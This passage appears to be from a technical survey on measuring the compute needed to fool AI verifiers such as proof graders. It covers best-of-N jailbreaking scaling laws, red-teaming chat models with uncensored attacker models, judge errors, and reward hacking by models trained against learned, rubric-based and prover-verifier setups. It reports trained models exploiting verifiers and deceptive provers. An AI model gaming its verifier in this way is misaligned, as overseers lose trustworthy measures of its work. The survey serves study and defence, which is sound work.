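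This theorem doesn't cover ordinary proof graders because the words of a proof depend heavily on each other. The attack also needs to look up the correct verdict for any input, which takes a lot of work for proofs. A follow-up, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), extends the result to some other ways of measuring change but notes that robust classifiers for images or voice remain possible. Even a polynomial-time attack could take more compute than anyone has.

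*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a task where the difficulty of a computation does protect the classifier. Each input carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a new signature, which is computationally infeasible if suitable one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. An attacker with unlimited compute can find a valid signature by trying them all.

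The protection also requires a limit on how much of the input the attacker may change. Each input includes its own public key, encoded so that replacing it would take too many changes. Someone submitting a proof to a grader faces no such limit, and could sign a wrong proof with a newly generated key pair. Requiring a trusted mathematician's signature would prevent this, but the mathematician would then have to check the proof, which is the grader's job. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect natural tasks such as image classification. They also prove that, when inputs are easy to sample, any gap between attackers with limited and unlimited compute implies that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve on average. Proving that a verifier is robust in this way would therefore require an assumption like those used in cryptography.

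A defender could also leave the verifier unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that a detector robust to changes up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier robust to changes half that size. That classifier would need an impractical amount of compute, so the proof doesn't rule out that detectors are easier to build in practice. But for 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which is a reason to doubt the claims.

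Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting attacks with correcting their effects when attacker and defender both have limited compute. They proved that for classification, a defender can do one if and only if it can do the other. This result covers a grader that only accepts or rejects. They also constructed a task with many correct answers where correction is possible but detection is not, provided that certain advanced forms of encryption, signatures and short proofs exist. A grader that also writes a critique might be closer to that case, but the constructed task does not resemble grading.

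In an expanded version of the same paper, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, let the attacker submit any input, which fits a proof grader better than a limit on changes does. They consider a contest in which the stronger side has the square of the weaker side's compute, say a trillion operations against a million. For every classification task that a model can learn, they prove that at least one of two things exists:

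- an attack with the larger budget that fools every defender with the smaller one, using inputs that look ordinary
- a defense with the larger budget that answers correctly or raises suspicion against every attacker with the smaller one

The proof treats attack and defense as a game and combines a few good strategies into a nearly optimal one. The theorem covers the task of accepting and rejecting proofs, if a model can learn it, but doesn't establish which of the two exists for that task. The defense it guarantees is also a special combination of models, which ordinary training may never produce. So a company can't use the theorem to work out how much compute an attacker would need to fool the grader it has trained.

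### Better attackers and better attacks

Measurements of attack compute also go out of date. Suppose that improved methods halve the compute needed for an attack every year. The grader that took 2,400 trillion FLOPs to fool at release would take 300 trillion three years later. FLOPs usually get cheaper as well, so the attack's price in dollars would fall even further.

Attackers can also become more capable without making more attempts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models to attack chat models in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers wouldn't refuse, then tried four methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

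For most targets, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the two scores. With the median values from their fits, the relation is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Take a target that scores 80%. An attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest one tested, should succeed on 9% of requests. An attacker that scores 80% should succeed on 31%, and one that scores 90% on 65%. The target and the number of attempts are the same in all three cases.

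More capable models are often larger and use more FLOPs per attempt, so compute accounts for part of this gain. But the attacker doesn't supply the compute used to train a freely available model. When a developer releases a stronger one, every attacker can download it, and Panfilov and colleagues advise companies to retest the systems they have already deployed. Success also depends on the attack method, and the best of the four kept working against targets that were further ahead of the attacker in capability.

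Conversely, each more capable generation of targets should be harder for an attacker of fixed ability, such as a human tester, to break. This is little help to the owner of an existing grader, who has to defend it against next year's attackers.

These results may not apply directly to proof graders. Success at attacking chat models correlated more strongly with social science scores than with science and mathematics scores, perhaps because the attacks rely on persuasion. Hiding a gap in a proof might depend more on mathematical skill. MMLU-Pro is also a rough proxy for the ability to attack or resist attack. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, and a weaker model trained specifically to attack might do better than its score suggests.

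### How far a cost curve answers the objection

Those who favor attack cost can reply that success rates also reflect only known attacks. A measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attack would achieve with the same budget, so an untried attack could do better. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no adaptive attacks and that such attacks would probably have tightened their bounds. But a risk-compute curve at least shows how much compute the testers used, and therefore where the evidence stops, while a report of "0% success" with no budget omits this.

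Testers can also combine attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) runs a large pool of attacks on image classifiers and keeps the result that is worst for the defender at each size of image change. Testers could do the same for each amount of compute. For all nine models in the earlier table, the template attack needed the least compute to reach 50% risk, but within ten steps the rewriting attack succeeded more often on several of them, including 98% against 86% on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A curve that took its points from both attacks would still be an upper bound on the compute the best attack needs, but a tighter one.

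The reply is right that going back to success rates wouldn't help, but it doesn't supply the lower bound that deterrence needs. An error in the cost can also do more damage here than an error in the success rate. A better attack can raise a measured success rate of 90% only to 100%, but it can divide a measured cost by any factor. A defender who relies on a high cost assumes that the best unknown attack isn't much better than the best known one. A public reward of the kind Schechter proposed gives that assumption some support, because outsiders can try attacks that the company's testers never considered.

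Defenders can also leave a margin for unknown attacks, but nobody has a long enough record of attacks on proof graders to know how large it should be. In the thief example, the cost is ten times the gain, but a tenfold margin would not have covered the 17-fold difference between the gradient and template attacks on Qwen2.5, both of which were already public.

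## How success grows with the number of attempts

If an attack takes millions of attempts to succeed, a tester may not have enough compute to measure that directly, even after settling on one attack. If success grew predictably with the number of attempts, the tester could run a hundred attempts per target and calculate the success rate for larger numbers.

The easiest case to study is the best-of-N attack, which makes N independent attempts on a target and needs only one to succeed. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested it on chat models with 159 harmful requests. Each attempt sent a random variation of a request, up to 10,000 times for text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000.

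The attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed the formula

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, which means that ten times as many attempts always divide −log(ASR) by the same factor. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied a lot. A curve of this form through the two Claude figures has an exponent of about 0.28. It reaches 90% at about 220,000 attempts and 93% at a million.

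Hughes and colleagues then fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. They were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often, so reaching a given success rate on those models took fewer attempts than forecast.

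A forecast like this applies only to the attack that produced the data. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with another published technique, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### Why the success rate follows a power law

For a single target, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for individual requests in the jailbreaking data and for 128 mathematics problems attempted by a family of small language models. It also showed that the power law appears only when we average over targets of very different difficulty.

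Suppose a prover is trying to get wrong proofs past a grader. For half of the theorems, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. For a quarter of them the chance is 1%, for an eighth it is 0.1%, and so on. After 100 attempts on a theorem in the easiest half, the chance that all of them have failed is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Across all theorems, the prover has failed on 33% after 100 attempts per theorem, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the failures, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30, even though the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially for each theorem.

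Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the success rate follows a power law with exponent b if, for small p, the share of targets with a per-attempt chance of success below p is proportional to p^b. The converse also holds under mild conditions. A small exponent means that many targets are extremely hard to break, so success grows slowly. If the chances were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the exponent would be 1.

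This also explains why Llama 3 8B, an open chat model, was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

The derivation doesn't depend on chat models, so it also applies to a proof grader as long as each theorem has a fixed chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent. A prover would violate these conditions if it learned from earlier verdicts or resubmitted the same proof to a deterministic grader. The exponent has to be measured for each grader and prover, and none of these papers measured it for a grader.

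### Forecasting from a small test

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances p follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α / (α + β), and a smaller α puts more targets close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

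ASR at N ≈ 1 − K × N^(−α), with K = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When the success rate is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the law that Hughes and colleagues found, with K as a and α as b. For small N, the formula is more accurate with N replaced by N + β + (α − 1)/2.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values Feng and colleagues used in a simulation to test their method, K is about 1.69. The attack succeeds on 9% of targets at the first attempt and 74% within 100. It takes about 17 attempts per target to reach 50%, 1,170 to reach 90% and 370,000 to reach 99%. Reducing the failures to a tenth always multiplies the number of attempts by 10^(1/0.4), or about 316.

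For the 4-billion-parameter grader described earlier, where one attempt takes 24 trillion FLOPs, an attack takes about 410 trillion FLOPs per theorem at a 50% success rate and 8.9 million trillion at 99%. An attack compute figure is therefore of little use without the success rate.

The forecast is also sensitive to α. The table shows what happens if α is slightly lower or higher and β stays at 4.

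| α | Success at 1 attempt | Success within 100 | Attempts for 50% | Attempts for 90% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 8% | 69% | 23 | 2,650 | 1.9 million |
| 0.40 | 9% | 74% | 17 | 1,170 | 370,000 |
| 0.45 | 10% | 78% | 14 | 620 | 104,000 |

The three cases look similar in a test of 100 attempts, but the number of attempts needed to reach 99% differs 18-fold between the top and bottom rows. With 159 targets, the standard error of α would be about 0.04 in this example even if the tester knew every target's chance exactly, so errors of this size are normal. Only adding targets can reduce them. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, 50 attempts per target gave almost as good an estimate as 1,000.

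### Why the average cost can be infinite

The mean number of attempts needed to break a target can be infinite even if the attack would eventually break every target. The mean is the sum, over every N from zero, of the chance that the attack still hasn't succeeded after N attempts. If that chance falls as N^(−α) and α is at most 1, the sum grows without limit. Feng and colleagues often found values of α below 1 for common attacks on chat models.

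In practice, every test has a maximum number of attempts, so the measured average is finite but depends on that maximum. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimate that *TRACE* uses (average budget divided by success rate) is about 54 attempts per exploit with a maximum of 100 attempts, 730 with a maximum of 10,000, and 11,000 with a maximum of a million, even though the verifier and the attack are the same. Reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a fixed success rate, such as 50% or 90%, avoids this problem.

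Whether the hardest targets matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs a wrong proof of one particular theorem accepted may be unlucky and need an enormous number of attempts. A thief who earns $100 for any accepted proof can try each theorem once. With a 9% success rate at the first attempt, that thief finds an exploit every 11 attempts on average, provided there are enough theorems to try. The number of attempts needed to succeed on 90% of theorems would greatly overstate how many this thief needs.

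The compute needed to reuse an exploit also depends on chance. Jailbreaks that had succeeded once worked only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again, so each successful reuse takes about five attempts on average. A grader that samples its reasoning before giving a verdict could likewise reject a wrong proof that it had accepted earlier.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

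Feng and colleagues tested their method on two chat models with three attacks and two judges, using the same 159 requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success frequency as its true chance of success, had an average error of 12.04 points.

The simpler method fails because it treats any request with no successes as unbreakable. A request with a 0.2% chance of breaking per attempt has an 82% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of breaking within 1,000. Fitting a Beta distribution accounts for such requests by using the rest of the data to estimate how many there are.

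Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar correction by fitting a distribution to the number of successes per target, including the share of targets with no successes. In simulated data with a known exponent, their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the error of an estimate from a line fitted to the success curve. They calculate that the line-fitting method would require 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to be as accurate.

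An error of a few percentage points in the predicted success rate can mean a large error in the predicted number of attempts. For random variations against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues predicted a success rate of 89.4% at 1,000 attempts, but the actual rate was 92.6% according to one of the judges. If α were 0.4, this forecast would overstate the attempts needed to reach a given success rate by a factor of about 2.4. Nine of their twelve forecasts were too low, one was exact and two were too high. Like the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues, they tended to make the models look harder to break than they were.

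They also directly forecast the number of attempts needed for 95% success in three cases. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197, when the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Errors of 4% to 19% are small for this kind of forecast, but none of the forecasts went much beyond twice the number of attempts in the test, so their accuracy is little evidence that a test of 100 attempts could reliably forecast a need for 370,000.

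The formula for these forecasts is

attempts needed = n × [(1 − ASR at n) / (1 − target success rate)]^(1/α)

where n is the number of attempts in the test. Feng and colleagues comment that a small α means risk grows quickly and the required budget can be modest, but their formula implies the opposite. A small α makes the exponent 1/α large, so the attacker needs many more attempts.

Even a rough forecast of success over many attempts can be better than comparing single attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write jailbreaks succeeded more often than random variations on the first attempt. By 15 attempts the random variations were ahead, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A tester who ranked the two attacks by their first attempts would have chosen the weaker one for an attacker who can make many attempts. The ranking of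 two graders by robustness could also reverse as the number of attempts grows.

### The dispute over what happens at large N

The power law depends on the hardest targets, which are also the ones that a small test gives the least information about. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how these targets behave.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the failure rate can change from a power law to an exponential when the attack is strong and the model is relatively weak. They describe both cases with one formula:

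failure rate ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here, C and ν are constants similar to K and α, and e^(−μ) is the highest chance that any target has of surviving one attempt. If some targets are almost certain to survive, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest target has a fixed chance of breaking, the exponential dominates at large N. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under a strong attack, Halder and colleagues found that the safest target had about a 0.9 chance of surviving one attempt. Such a target would have a 0.003% chance of surviving 100 attempts.

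If they are right, a power law fitted to early attempts can greatly overstate the number of attempts needed for a high success rate. Suppose the prover has at least a 0.1% chance of proving any given theorem on each attempt. Then about 4,600 attempts are enough for 99% success, compared with 370,000 in the earlier example. A defender who relied on the larger figure would overestimate the number of attempts an attacker needs by a factor of 80.

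Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, replies that the change to an exponential could be an effect of using a limited set of test requests. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once the attack has broken almost everything else, that request accounts for most of the average failure rate, and the attack's failure rate on a single request falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The change is therefore not evidence about harder requests outside the set. In Biroli's data on 400 requests, random subsets showed the same change, and it came later in larger subsets.

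This explanation leaves the question partly open because Biroli tested random noise added to the request, while Halder and colleagues used jailbreak text optimized by a search. Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks that improve through iteration, and a strong enough attack might give every possible request a minimum chance of breaking that is above zero. For an attacker who only cares about the theorems on a fixed list, the exponential holds under either explanation. The two explanations differ in what they imply for untested theorems.

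Biroli also disputes the power law. The exponent measured between neighboring values of N rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A Beta distribution would also make the exponent rise somewhat at small N, but it would level off at α. Biroli instead assumes that the logarithm of each request's chance of success roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. Success then grows faster and faster relative to any power law, which could explain why the earlier forecasts tended to be too low.

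This model predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 for two versions of Qwen2.5. The Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. But the fit used 30,000 responses per request (300 to each of 100 variations), three times as many as the attack it predicted. The result is therefore evidence for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a small test is enough to predict the failure rate.

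The average number of attempts needed to break a request can be finite or infinite, depending on the choice of distribution. With Biroli's fitted values for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, a typical request takes about 80 attempts, and the mean across requests is about 380. A Beta distribution with α below 1 can look similar over the first few hundred attempts but imply an infinite mean number of attempts.

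### Targets that never break

Some targets may have no chance of breaking under a given attack, in which case the success rate levels off below 100%. Both sides of this dispute assume instead that every target can be broken eventually. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests to three open chat models protected by a published defense. One attack never succeeded on 33, 78 and 85 of the requests, depending on the model, and another never succeeded on 97, 100 and 100.

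These numbers don't show whether the surviving requests are unbreakable or just hard, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts could have any chance of success from zero to about 3% per attempt.

Suppose a prover has fooled a grader on 74% of theorems within 100 attempts. If the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 is right, reaching 90% takes 1,170 attempts in total. If each remaining theorem has a 0.3% chance per attempt, it takes about 420. If the grader can't be fooled on the remaining theorems, the prover never reaches 90%. The test can't rule out any of these possibilities, because 100 attempts on a theorem with a 0.3% chance all fail 74% of the time.

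The tester can learn more by making another 1,000 attempts on each surviving theorem. This would break about 95% of them if each has a 0.3% chance of breaking per attempt, about 61% if the Beta distribution is right, and none if they are unbreakable. With 159 theorems, about 41 would have survived the first test, so the second takes at most 41,000 attempts. That is far fewer than it takes to measure how many attempts 99% success requires, but it still wouldn't reveal theorems that take a million attempts to break.

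### How judge errors grow with N

The judge's false successes add up over repeated attempts. If the judge mistakes 0.1% of failed attempts for successes and these errors are independent, about 10% of unbroken targets will appear broken after 100 attempts each, and 63% after 1,000. With 159 targets, 1,000 attempts each would produce about 100 apparent exploits even if the verifier never made a mistake.

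*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 50 harmful requests, without using a jailbreak. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases reported success on all 50 requests, while a language model that assessed the content reported success on 25. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

The choice between two language models as judges can matter almost as much. Zhang and colleagues had two judges assess the same responses, one checking whether the response carried out the harmful request and the other looking for harmful content or intent. In the most extreme case, the first judge counted 1.9% of individual attempts as successful and the second counted 18.2%. After 100 attempts per request, they counted 41 and 99 out of 100 requests as broken, respectively.

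False successes also change the shape of the curve. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of reporting success on any failed attempt, every target appears to have at least a 0.1% chance of breaking on each attempt. The apparent failure rate therefore eventually falls exponentially, even if the true one follows a power law.

This may have contributed to the early turn in Biroli's data. For the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the curve became exponential at about 100 attempts with one judge, but was still not exponential by 10,000 attempts with a stricter judge. In a blind check, human reviewers found that only 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge.

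Missed successes distort the measurement less. A judge that randomly misses half of them makes the attack appear to need about twice as many attempts but doesn't change the exponent.

Hughes and colleagues read every flagged response themselves and removed the false successes. But the attack had already stopped on the requests that produced them and did not resume, which made the success rate for some models appear to level off. To avoid this, a tester has to check each apparent success as it happens and continue the attack if it is false.

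The tester of a proof grader can avoid most false successes by asking the prover to prove statements with known counterexamples. Any proof the grader accepts is then an exploit, and nobody has to find the error in it. But this test may overestimate the compute needed to get a wrong proof of a true theorem accepted, because a grader that detects that a statement is false can reject the proof without finding the faulty step.

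## When the attacker is the model being trained

When a model trains against a verifier, its attempts aren't independent, because each accepted output makes similar outputs more likely. An exploit found by chance can therefore become common. The training run of DeepSeek's prover, for example, is a search for whatever the proof grader accepts. If researchers can measure how much of this optimization a verifier withstands before the outputs get worse, that amount might serve as a measure of the compute needed to attack it.

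### The overoptimization laws

Human judgments of quality are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. The 6-billion-parameter model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a chat model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold reward.

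Best-of-n sampling has the chat model write n answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the chat model itself so that its answers score higher.

To put the amount of optimization on one scale, they used the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it is than the original to give that answer. For best-of-n there is an exact formula:

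KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL, the gain in gold reward over the original model followed

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each verifier and method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The second can't hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

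Both curves rise to a peak, where the slope is zero, and then fall. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, with a gain of a²/4b. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × e^(a/b − 1).

The peak is a natural break point, since any further optimization lowers true quality, but a small error in the fitted b causes a large error in the compute needed to reach it. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.1 for a proof grader under best-of-n. The peak is at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates, or 34,000 trillion FLOPs per problem at the earlier figure of 24 trillion per attempt. If b is 10% lower, reaching the peak takes about 6,100 candidates and 146,000 trillion FLOPs, while the gain at the peak rises by only 11%.

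Larger verifiers withstood more optimization before they failed. For both methods, b fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed, so the fall in b explains the improvement. If a/b rises from 3 to 4, for instance, the peak moves to 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL.

The size of the chat model made little difference. Against the same verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable attackers broke chat models more often. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and warn that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a verifier deliberately. The laws may fail for models that can do so.

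*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning law also fits well for methods that train a chat model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, had a similar error, so it's unclear from these data which formula is right.

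### More labels for the verifier

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the verifier learns from M comparisons between answers. They prove that the gain can't exceed

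σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of about log(pM), more optimization can't help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answer is best. They also prove that some verifier and set of comparisons achieve a gain of the same form with √M in place of M.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1. The bounds therefore imply that the number of candidates worth searching grows as a power of the number of comparisons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1. A defender who doubles the number of comparisons can search 1.4 to 2 times as many candidates before the gains stop.

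The experiments tested the height of the peak rather than its position, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest verifier, the peak gain grew with √(log M) (R² of 0.992), but log M fit almost as well (0.990). For two larger verifiers with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better.

### What a break point leaves out

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, so the same verifier has a different break point for each method. A break point, like an attack cost, is only meaningful for a named attack. A model can change in ways that raise the KL without affecting the score or the quality, and a small, well-aimed change could do a lot of damage. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare methods.

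The peak is also an average over many questions, and exploits of individual questions can appear much earlier. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, a verifier with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. With 100, it scored a tornado highest, at almost four times the sponge's score. An attacker who needs a wrong answer accepted only once would therefore have succeeded with 100 candidates.

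With 30,000 candidates, the same verifier picked the answer "a pothole". The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge answer. The gold reward in these experiments is also learned, so the true break point may come earlier than the measured one.

### A verifier that program execution can check

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, avoided this problem by using small programs, which a computer can score by running them. In each task, the hidden target is a four-step program in a six-symbol language. A candidate program's gold reward is the share of eight test cases on which its output is right. The learned verifier is a simple regression fitted on 1,000 labeled programs per task, and its only input is which symbols a program contains.

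A single random program scored 0.079 on average over 60 tasks. When the execution check picked the best of N candidates, gold reward rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. When the learned verifier picked instead, gold reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's own score kept rising.

This fall is steeper than the best-of-n law predicts. Under that law, a verifier that peaks at N = 512 should keep 98% of its peak gain at N = 2,048. In a related run on the same kind of task, the verifier's top choice out of 512 scored 0.154, which suggests that only about a third of the gain survived. Some of the difference may be noise, since there were only 60 tasks. The law was also fitted to language-model verifiers and may not describe such a crude one.

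The collapse also did not appear in a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs. The weak verifier's gold reward leveled off, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096. With a stronger verifier, gold reward kept rising, from 0.056 for one candidate to 0.357 for 4,096. Any break point for the stronger verifier under this attack is therefore above 4,096 candidates.

At N = 4,096, the stronger verifier's choices still had only 59% of the gold reward that the execution check achieved, so it wasted much of the search. In a simple model where score and quality are normally distributed with correlation ρ, a verifier needs roughly N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier that sees N. For ρ = 0.5 and N = 16, that is about 65,000. In simulations, the formula overstated the number by a factor of 8 to 24 at small N. Average quality never peaks and then falls as N grows in this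 model, so a verifier can select poorly without making the outputs worse.

Noise can also create a false peak. Reddy M and Karmakar had planned to count a decline whenever the final gold reward was below the highest of 13 measurements for the same task. They later realized that this rule would also count a steadily rising curve with some noise as a decline.

### Relabeling what the verifier prefers

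In another experiment, they repaired the verifier as it was being exploited. Each round, they ran the 32 programs out of 512 that the verifier scored highest, added the true results to its training data and refitted it. Over ten rounds, its average error on the selected programs (the "drift") fell from 0.101 to 0.075, and the gold reward of its top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With an unchanged verifier, gold reward fell to 0.125.

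Gao and colleagues had worked out what fresh verifiers might do for reinforcement learning. If training covers the distance d in k equal stretches, with a new verifier for each, their law becomes

gain = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The peak then moves to k times the distance. This assumes that a and b stay the same for every new verifier, which may not hold over many rounds.

Reddy M and Karmakar also report how much compute an active attacker used. Their adversary tried 16 changes to a program at each step and kept the one with the highest score. It ran for 250 steps, which is 4,000 scored programs per task. Against the unchanged verifier, its score reached its maximum within about 15 steps, or 240 programs, with a gold reward of only 0.178. When the defender ran 25 of the adversary's programs after every 25 steps and refitted the verifier, gold reward reached 0.297.

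The larger version used 300 steps and three adversaries, one of which detected each refit and moved to programs that the defender hadn't checked. The unchanged verifier overrated the final programs by 0.26 to 0.28, and the refitted one by at most 0.04. The attack budget is stated but fixed, so these results show how much the verifier errs after a given amount of search, but not how much more search an attacker would need to bring back the original error.

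They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on short Python problems for 400 steps, using a simple learned code verifier as the reward. The table gives the highest and final gold reward, measured by running the programs' tests.

| Source of the reward | Best gold reward | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier, never updated | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Same verifier, refitted on a language model's judgments | 0.635 | 0.288 |
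| Same verifier, refitted on test results | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results directly | 0.687 | 0.460 |

Both refitted verifiers received labels for 10% of the outputs every 25 steps. The model trained against the fixed verifier ended up writing useless programs of about 17 tokens. But gold reward also fell by a third in the last row, where the model was trained on the gold reward itself and had nothing to exploit. Some of the decline in the other rows must therefore have a cause other than exploitation, such as unstable training or a best window that was high by chance. Each row also comes from a single training run.

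### Exploiting a rubric

Program tests can't grade a medical answer, so developers often give the verifier a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained chat models against such verifiers and had three stronger models from different companies check the marks.

Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers reject. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 training iterations earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and a 7-billion-parameter model in training, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The rates for 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on medical questions also started near 39% and rose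 by about 25 points. As in the earlier results on chat-model size, a larger model in training did not exploit the verifier noticeably faster.

A stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, had rates of 15% to 21% on medical questions and 19% to 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the checkers on 83% of medical criteria and the stronger verifier on 92%, and the gap between the two grew much larger under optimization.

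The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise because the model is running out of real improvements, even if the number of exploits per checkpoint stays the same. HealthBench, a separate medical test, gives clearer evidence of a break point. With the weak verifier, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong verifier, scores were still rising at the end of training.

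Even the strong verifier was limited by its rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original and found the trained model's answers less accurate, concise and relevant. The verifier had applied the criteria fairly well, but the criteria rewarded answers for what they included and did not cover many ways an answer could be wrong. Whether the verifier failed depends on which group's judgment is treated as the gold standard.

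### Training against a deceptive prover

Prover-verifier games use the same optimization pressure to make the verifier stronger. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* tested the result by freezing the verifier and giving the prover more resources. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign but could inspect only part of it, and the prover told it where to look. Even after the prover was trained further, every claim the verifier accepted was true. When an optimizer searched directly for the most convincing message, 99% of the accepted claims were true. When the verifier had been trained with a cooperative prover instead, none of the claims it accepted were true under either attack.

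This verifier was hard to fool because it had learned to look at the indicated spot and check for the plus, and an ordinary proof grader has no check that simple.

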